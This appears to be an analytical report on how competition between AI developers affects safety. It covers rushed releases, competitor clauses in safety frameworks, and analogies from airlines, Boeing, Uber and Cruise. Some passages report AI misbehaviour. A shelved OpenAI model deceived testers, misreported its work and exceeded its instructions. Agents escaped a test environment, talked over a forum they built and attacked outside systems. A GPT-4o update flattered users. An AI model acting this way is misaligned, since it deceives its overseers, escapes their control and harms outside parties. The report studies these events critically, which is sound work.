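DeepSeek, a Chinese entrant, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 matched some of OpenAI's best results at a much lower price, and anyone could download its weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but Altman had already said, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks. OpenAI published a system card at launch, and there is no sign that it shortened its tests.

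OpenAI released deep research, a tool for writing long reports, to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February without a system card. It published the card 23 days later, when it extended access to more users. OpenAI said it had completed safety tests and reviews before the first release. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the documented shortcut was releasing the product before publishing information about the tests.

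Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave R1, from the entrant DeepSeek, 50 disguised harmful requests, and it refused none of them. But the largest Llama model from Meta, an incumbent in social media, failed on 96%. Those two results were much closer to each other than to the result for the most resistant model in the test, which was OpenAI's.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. METR also said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks. It released o3 22 days after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Altman had planned to include o3 in a later model rather than release it separately, but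 changed this plan ten days after Google's launch. He gave technical reasons for the change, so the timing only suggests that Google's launch influenced it.

The roles reversed most clearly at the end of 2025, when OpenAI responded to a launch by Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November to very good reviews, and about two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on health and shopping tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but hadn't determined its date.

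The employees were reportedly concerned about the model's quality, and there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI skipped safety tests. The code red also delayed several products that might have had safety problems of their own, because OpenAI moved people to ChatGPT.

OpenAI behaved differently once rivals were close behind, but the change began well before its own code red. It took about seven months over GPT-4, when it was far ahead, and about a week over an important set of tests for GPT-4o, when it no longer was. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader's care depends on the size of its lead. OpenAI was more of an incumbent when it hurried GPT-4o than when it took care with GPT-4, so existing profits and a famous name didn't slow it down.

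The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 was a bigger advance than GPT-4o, so testers had more to learn about it. OpenAI has also released models much more often since then, and some of the work on each model carries over to the next. With reused work and automation, testers may have covered in a week in 2024 what took a month in 2022. But automation can't fully explain the shorter testing time if testers said they needed longer.

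A company can also ignore warnings because users like its product, without pressure from a competitor. In April 2025, when no particular launch had provoked it, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made the model flatter users and encourage bad decisions. It withdrew the update within days, and later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt that something was off but that it had given more weight to favourable reactions from users.

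### Companies that waited

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had held Claude back in 2022 and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. A rival's launch made Anthropic more willing to release its model, as it did with Google. But Anthropic's stated reason was that the release would now do less to advance the frontier of publicly available AI, whereas Google feared losing customers.

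Anthropic probably lost a great deal by holding Claude back. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, it might have had the success that ChatGPT had that November. Saying that it chose to wait is convenient for a company that came second, but Anthropic had trained the model months before ChatGPT's launch, so we don't have to rely entirely on its explanation.

OpenAI showed similar restraint in July 2025. Altman postponed a promised model with downloadable weights to run extra safety tests, on the same day that Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its powerful Kimi K2. He said that a company can't take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released its models on 5 August.

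OpenAI's delay made sense even with a rival ahead, because a mistake would have been permanent. OpenAI also had less reason than Moonshot to hurry, because a free model might draw customers away from OpenAI's paid ones (the replacement effect). The delay was short enough that either safety concerns or the replacement effect could explain it.

Apple is an incumbent that waited for more ordinary reasons. It had promised a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, but in March 2025 it announced a delay because the product wasn't reliable enough. People were unlikely to give up their iPhones over the delay, since they could use ChatGPT on them. Apple's profits weren't very contestable, so waiting put little of them at risk. Apple had been less patient with its AI summaries of news alerts, which it suspended in January 2025 after they invented headlines and attributed them to the BBC.

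Some companies also held back models in 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Withholds New AI Model, Citing Safety Risks* reported one such decision, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September. These cases are harder to assess because outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

These decisions and the rushed launches suggest that companies are more willing to delay a release if they can't reverse it or don't expect to lose many customers by waiting. Neither condition depends on whether the company is new. A start-up with patient investors may wait, and a rich company may rush if it sees a chance to take customers from a richer one.

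### Objections inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Safety experts alleged that this rating required protections against a model that deceives its developers or works against them, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI disputed that its rules required them in this case (Fortune, 2026). The two companies must have prepared their releases in parallel, so neither launch can have caused the other company to shorten its tests. But each may have hurried because it expected the other to launch soon.

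By September, researchers were objecting to the speed of AI development as a whole rather than to a particular launch. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over the industry's attitude to safety, and many other researchers publicly agreed with him, according to Millar (2026) in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation put AI safety in the spotlight. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported researchers' concern that the leading companies were racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

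Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman supported him. But in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, published that month, Mills (2026) wrote that their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and would have to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. A high valuation gives a company more to lose both from a disaster and from falling behind.

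Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

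These accounts are mostly anonymous, and they are predictions of what executives might do, not records of a release that went ahead over objections. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security. After Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei also promised not to speed up training and deployment until the company was confident enough in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

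Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI because they thought it put growth before safety. Similar complaints from Anthropic's own staff are some evidence that a company's origins don't protect it from competitive pressure once it has large investors and a close rival. But employees of a company that advertises its caution may expect more of it and feel freer to object when it falls short.

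One proposal in these debates was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would remove the pressure to release them early, but an unreleased model can still endanger people outside the company. Mills noted that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and communicated through a message forum they had built.

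## Company safety rules that depend on competitors

The models of racing firms assume that each firm decides how careful to be based on what its rivals do. Economists call this rule a reaction function and usually have to infer it from firms' behavior. AI companies have published parts of their reaction functions in their safety frameworks.

### What each company promises

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and it rates dangerous models as High or Critical. If another developer builds or releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the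 overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

The most detailed clauses are in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. They describe three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses this term for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or for a point at which AI roughly doubles the speed of AI progress. Its promises for those two situations don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it helps people build weapons.

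Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, it wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It named no trigger and no minimum that it would keep to.

Meta's framework from the same month has no clause about rivals, but its strictest threshold has a similar effect. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the promise would no longer apply.

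| Framework | Trigger | What the company still promises | Does being ahead matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | To announce any relaxation, stay safer than the rival and not meaningfully add to overall risk | Not directly |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, the promise ends when the lead does |
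| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they contain the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific | No |
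| Meta, 2025 | Another model already makes the same attack possible | The strictest limit no longer applies | Yes, the first firm faces the limit |

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before relaxing its own requirements, so the stricter ones stay if it can't tell. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. It hasn't promised to wait if it can't tell, or if a careless rival is close behind. In most of the race models, a close and careless rival is the most dangerous situation.

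In a note on an April revision, Anthropic (2026) said explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. These statements have some value, but a company doesn't need a policy to be free to pause.

Some of Anthropic's promises don't depend on what competitors do. It has promised to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones against people with basic technical training who want help making chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

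### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's framework used to include a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Even before then, Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time, and since October 2024 the policy had let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

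The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused development to work on safety while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but changed the rule because it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

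The strength of this argument depends mostly on what rivals do when one company pauses. If they continue at the same speed with equally dangerous models, a pause adds little safety. But they may slow down too, because they have less to fear from a competitor that has stopped. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint led the other two to ease off a little and lowered the total risk. The argument is also weak for a company with a long lead, because it loses nothing to rivals by waiting. Anthropic accepts this in its appendix, where it promises to delay in that case.

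Any company can argue that pausing would leave AI development to less careful competitors. Most developers probably believe they are more careful than average, and if each of them refuses to pause for this reason, nobody pauses. The argument may still be correct for one of them, but outsiders can't easily tell which.

Critics worry that each exception makes the next one easier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI was still mildly favourable overall. It thought that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice, and it valued the new risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

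The order of events fits the critics' worry. Google DeepMind and Meta published their wording in February 2025, OpenAI followed in April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. But all four companies faced the same competition, so they may have reached similar rules without copying one another.

I think GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worth little.

But a public promise to pause is also embarrassing to break, so Anthropic removed a source of pressure on itself when it dropped the promise.

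### How two reasonable rules can undo each other

Suppose firms A and B each have a chatbot that answers 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Both have promised not to make any change that raises their combined total of such answers by more than 20%. A may relax its safeguards only if B's are weaker, and must stay safer than B, much as OpenAI has promised. B may relax its safeguards whenever the extra risk is small compared with the existing risk. These rules are simpler than the real ones.

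B loosens its filters to attract users and now answers 14. This adds 4 to a total of 20, the most its 20% limit allows. B is now less careful than A, so A's clause applies and A moves to 13, which raises the total by 12.5%, from 24 to 27. B can then measure its next increase against 27 instead of 20, so that increase can be larger.

| Round | B answers | A answers | Combined total | Combined total if the law allows at most 15 each |
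|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 37 | 29 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 | 51 | 29 |
| 4 | 36 | 35 | 71 | 29 |

After four rounds, the total is more than three times its starting value. Neither firm has broken a promise, and Firm A has been the safer of the two since the first round.

A legal minimum for safety stops this. If no chatbot may answer more than 15, B has to stop there in the second round, and A stops at 14 because it must stay safer than B. The firms could also stop the decline in safety themselves by measuring every change against the original total of 20. B's first step would then use up the whole allowance and A couldn't relax its rules, though this would reward whichever firm relaxed first.

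Anthropic's unconditional promise on weapons works as a partial minimum, as long as the company doesn't rewrite its policy. OpenAI's clause has no fixed minimum, because the level of safeguards OpenAI must exceed depends on the rival. If a start-up released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with very weak ones, and the only other limit would be its own judgement of the overall risk.

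### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A rule binds a company only if it changes what the company does. In 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders two chances to look for such a change.

The first case was in August, when OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August. It released the Astra model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

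The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards, so the rule may well have caused the pause. OpenAI also paused while its closest rival kept going, which competition supposedly prevents companies from doing. But OpenAI restarted only ten days after the announcement, so it lost little by pausing.

The second chance came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, added that the model would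 go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within what users had authorised. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI planned to work on making its next models safer instead.

This is a real cancellation of a planned product, which is rare. Still, the launch condition suggests that OpenAI may not have needed a rule to make it:

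- GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days. A slightly better model would mostly have replaced profit that OpenAI was already earning, so B − C was probably small.
- An assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers, who can leave. OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, so another incident could have been very expensive.
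- Altman, Amodei and others had called for a slowdown that month, which may have made OpenAI less afraid of falling behind.

The decision is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would apply the competitor clause. That clause covers weapons, hacking and self-improvement, but the faults OpenAI described were dishonesty and exceeding instructions. We don't know what OpenAI would do if a model failed a test for one of the covered dangers and a rival had just released something equally dangerous.

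Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but didn't want to rely on companies making similar decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight because outsiders can't see how OpenAI reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

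A day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from staff some months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, the company's caution in September may have come more from those incidents than from its framework.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

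The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores it therefore owes no damages or fines under the Accord itself, but its reputation might suffer somewhat. Customers or investors might also sue under ordinary law if the company had misled them about its audits. The Accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so the signatories may be careful partly to avoid stricter rules.

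The signatories and the government already disagree about how much the Accord achieves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu summarised the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop or release models, and Gan's model suggests that safety duties without such a limit would do fairly little to reduce the danger from a race.

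Outside evaluators could still make the companies' clauses work better. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before relaxing its own, and Anthropic needs strong evidence that its rivals are careful before it promises to match them. Neither can learn this reliably from a competitor's press releases. If the same evaluators examined every signatory's models and published comparable results, a careful company could prove it, and rivals would have less excuse to assume it was careless.

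### Do shared rules restrain entrants or exclude them?

The Accord's signatories are mostly rich companies, and it doesn't bind start-ups or Chinese developers that haven't signed. These developers can take customers from the signatories by being less careful. They can also make the signatories less careful, because a single dangerous model from an unregulated entrant could trigger OpenAI's clause. Exempting small firms from safety rules may therefore weaken safety at large firms too.

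The opposite complaint is that incumbents use safety to keep entrants out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from newcomers. When Altman proposed licences for the most capable models to the US Senate in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect its lead, although he said the rules shouldn't burden small companies. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. Barez also asked how the proposed slowdown could bring in outside evaluators without companies capturing the rules for their own benefit.

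In the report's first worked example, the entrant gained 5 by launching. If every developer had to spend 5 on audits, the entrant would gain nothing and stay out, even if its product were perfectly safe. The incumbent would then have no close rival, so its F would fall from 5 to 0. It would lose 1 by launching the new product, so it would keep selling the old one. The rule would prevent some accidents by keeping the new product off the market, without making it safer.

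The evidence that AI companies seek safety regulation to protect themselves from competitors is mixed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have regulated the most expensive models, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them. But the bill would have spared most entrants. Anthropic supported SB 53, which also puts its heaviest duties on large developers, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". So these bills would mostly have burdened incumbents more than entrants. A licensing system that applied to every developer would be a better reason to suspect incumbents of seeking protection.

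Private agreements could exclude entrants even without new legislation. Nvidia sells chips to AI start-ups and Google rents computing power to them, so the two could make safety audits a condition of supply. This would reach careless entrants, which voluntary accords cannot do, but it would also let established companies decide who may compete with them. Competitors that jointly refused to supply a start-up could be breaking American antitrust law.

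Much of the conflict comes from basing rules on company size. A government could instead require audits of any model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of the company's size, and pay for the audits of companies that can't afford them. Entrants with harmless products would then face no extra cost, and larger companies couldn't use an entrant's dangerous model as an excuse to relax their own safety rules.

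## Evidence from airlines, cars and other industries

Chatbots have been popular for only four years, too short a time to compare companies' records on rare accidents. Airlines have kept such records for decades. The United States also opened its airline market to newcomers on a known date, and government investigators look into every serious crash.

### New airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Congress then lifted these controls, and dozens of new airlines entered. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the first decade of research on their safety.

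In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) found that between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's chance of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established jet airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one crash each. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but we can infer very little from it about any particular new airline.

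Most studies that counted both fatal and non-fatal accidents found that new airlines had accident rates no higher than those of established airlines. One study put the new airlines' rate at 44% of the established airlines' rate, other things equal, and suggested that regulators had watched the new airlines more closely. However, Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had four times as many fatal accidents per flight as established ones and nearly four times as many accidents due to pilot error, perhaps because their pilots had less experience.

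The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World, a charter airline that moved into scheduled flights after deregulation in 1978, had two accidents in about 39,000 flights. Studies of fatal accidents count it as an entrant, although it was already flying before deregulation.

More new airlines appeared in the early 1990s. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, compared airlines in their first five years with older ones. Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999) compared 14 new jet airlines with 14 established ones. The table gives rates per million flights. An incident is a less serious event, such as an engine malfunction.

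| Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents, 1979–85 (Oster and Zorn) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| All accidents, larger aircraft, 1990–94 (GAO) | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| All accidents, commuter aircraft, 1990–94 (GAO) | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Accidents and incidents, jets, 1991–95 (Savage) | 75.9 | 50.5 |
| Pilot deviations, jets, 1991–95 (Savage) | 14.8 | 24.6 |

GAO's figures imply that the very wide gap for larger aircraft rests on four accidents in about 300,000 flights. At the established airlines' rate, we would expect about one. Four or more would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

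GAO also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, opened twice as many enforcement cases per flight against new airlines as against established ones. But it inspected the larger new airlines about three times as often, so it had more chances to find violations.

Growing fast may affect safety more than being new does. The incident rate of the larger new airlines more than tripled between their first and second years. FAA officials suspected that the airlines had expanded their fleets faster than they could train staff and maintain aircraft. A start-up whose chatbot suddenly becomes popular could have a similar problem.

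Newcomers with worse safety records can still make the public safer. Savage estimated that the new airlines' higher accident rate caused about 1.3 extra deaths a year, while deregulation as a whole saved 200 to 300 lives by getting people to fly instead of drive. A slightly unsafe AI product might also do some good by replacing something more dangerous, though it is hard to see what more dangerous thing a system that helps people make weapons would replace.

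### Airlines short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether airlines have more accidents after bad financial years, using records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The main financial measure was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

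Rose's results suggest that a lack of money itself causes some accidents. To check whether some managers are simply good at both making money and preventing accidents, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, and the link between profits and safety became stronger.

The effect was largest among small airlines, and there was no clear effect among the biggest. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was also associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in bad years, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. If the first explanation is right, a well-funded AI start-up should be about as careful as an incumbent, but if the second is right, the start-up will be careful only if someone inspects it.

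Savage pointed out that three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, profitable airlines could buy safer jets sooner, which might explain the result even if no airline skimped on maintenance.

A later study by Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated link between profitability and safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

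One possible reason is that a manager who is just short of a target can reach it with a small cut in safety spending, while one who is far short can't. Both studies could be right, since an airline may have thin margins every year and still be close to its target. But Madsen's result is some evidence against the theory that desperate firms take the most risk. An AI company just short of a revenue target might be more tempted to cut corners than one with no hope of reaching it.

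### ValuJet

ValuJet started flying in October 1993 with two aircraft. It had 52 by 11 May 1996, when Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (1997) quotes a senior vice president who joined ValuJet in 1994 and found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth." Early in 1995, he and the company's president decided to add no more than 21 aircraft a year, but ValuJet added at least 26 that year.

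ValuJet contracted out its heavy maintenance. One contractor, SabreTech, had agreed to pay $2,500 for each day it returned an aircraft late, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*. Three-quarters of the people who worked on the ValuJet aircraft at SabreTech were temporary workers from other firms.

SabreTech's mechanics removed about 144 expired oxygen generators, which can still become very hot if set off. They signed a form saying they had fitted safety caps, although they had no caps. A clerk then described five boxes of the generators as empty canisters, and ValuJet staff loaded them onto Flight 592.

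The NTSB blamed SabreTech for packing the generators badly, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB had asked for both in 1988, after a fire on an American Airlines jet. The FAA abandoned the idea in 1993 because it would have cost more than $350 million. When ValuJet crashed, about 2,800 older aircraft still had holds of this type, so established airlines faced part of the same risk.

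ValuJet's rapid growth and reliance on contractors fit the theory that entrants are careless. An AI start-up that builds on another company's model similarly relies on that company for most of its product's safety work. In 1997 ValuJet merged with a smaller airline and took its name, AirTran, which was an easy way for a young company to leave a bad reputation behind.

### What customers can see

Savage argued in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines rarely compete on safety because passengers, though they dread crashes, can't tell a careful airline from an average one.

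Passengers soon return after a crash. In the first years after deregulation, an American airline that had a fatal crash lost 10 to 15% of one month's traffic in total, according to an estimate in Rose's review based on only 13 accidents. In Taiwan, airlines that had a crash lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for two and a half months. Their rivals, including careful ones, also lost about 5% for a while.

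Restaurant customers can't usually see the kitchen either. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie used inspection scores from Los Angeles County to compare chains with independent restaurants. Chain restaurants were cleaner, as we would expect if a bad meal at one branch puts people off the others. Chains may also have better training and newer kitchens.

The comparison within chains is more convincing. Branches run by franchisees had lower hygiene standards than branches the chain owned. Franchisees follow much the same procedures but bear only part of the damage that poor hygiene does to the brand. Companies that put a famous developer's model into their own apps may have a similar incentive to free-ride on the developer's reputation.

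Reputation alone didn't ensure good hygiene, even at restaurants with many regular customers. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, and hygiene improved. An earlier paper by Jin and Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader attributed that fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades were introduced, so the health benefit is much less certain than the improvement in hygiene.

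### When customers want the unsafe version

Airline passengers and diners at least want safety. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet legal pollution limits. The driver wants the car to pass, and other people breathe the fumes if the garage is too lenient.

Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages also used leniency to win business. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they couldn't attract drivers by cutting prices. The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and didn't observe anyone cheating. Garages may differ in the cars they test, although the study adjusted for the cars' characteristics.

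In *Essays on Strategic Risk Taking Under Competition*, Ostler (2013) found similar behaviour among American liver transplant centres. Until 2002, patients in intensive care had priority for donated livers, so a centre could move its patients up the queue by putting them in intensive care unnecessarily. New centres used intensive care more than established ones did. When the rules changed to rank patients by test results, intensive care use fell, and the drop was larger at new centres. Fewer new centres opened after the change.

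The rule change removed the reason to cheat but didn't make patients healthier, so sicker patients at new centres are an unlikely explanation. The cheating hurt patients waiting at other hospitals, who had no say in it.

I think these two studies are the best evidence that entrants are worse when the harm falls on third parties. A newcomer with no reputation and little room to compete on price can still offer to bend the rules. Similarly, Grok gave users images that other chatbots refused to make.

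### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing shared the market for large passenger jets with only one serious rival, Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design.

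The result, the 737 MAX, entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Official inquiries differed on how far schedule pressure was to blame. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, but schedule pressure wasn't among them. In a September 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee put production pressure first among its main themes. It described a push to cut costs and keep to the schedule in order to compete with the A320neo. It also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% reported feeling undue pressure.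 An international panel of aviation regulators had already found signs of such pressure.

Boeing took almost six years from launching the 737 MAX programme to delivering the first aircraft, so it didn't rush the way Google rushed Bard. Instead, commercial pressure made it harder to reopen decisions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

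In the launch condition, Boeing had a very large R and A, and the 737 MAX crashes cost it roughly $20 billion. Potential losses that large should make a firm extremely careful, but only if its managers recognise the danger, and Boeing underestimated how often MCAS would misfire and how badly pilots would cope. Boeing also knew that airlines couldn't all switch to Airbus, which had years of orders to fill.

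### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is itself an AI system, and the person it injures is often not a customer. Uber was an incumbent in ride-hailing when it began to develop self-driving cars. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the technology existential for the company, since a rival without drivers to pay could take its business.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving and, a few months earlier, had cut the number of supervisors per test car from two to one. The remaining supervisor was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave this as the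 probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

General Motors controlled Cruise, which operated driverless robotaxis. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators and later admitted filing a false report. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

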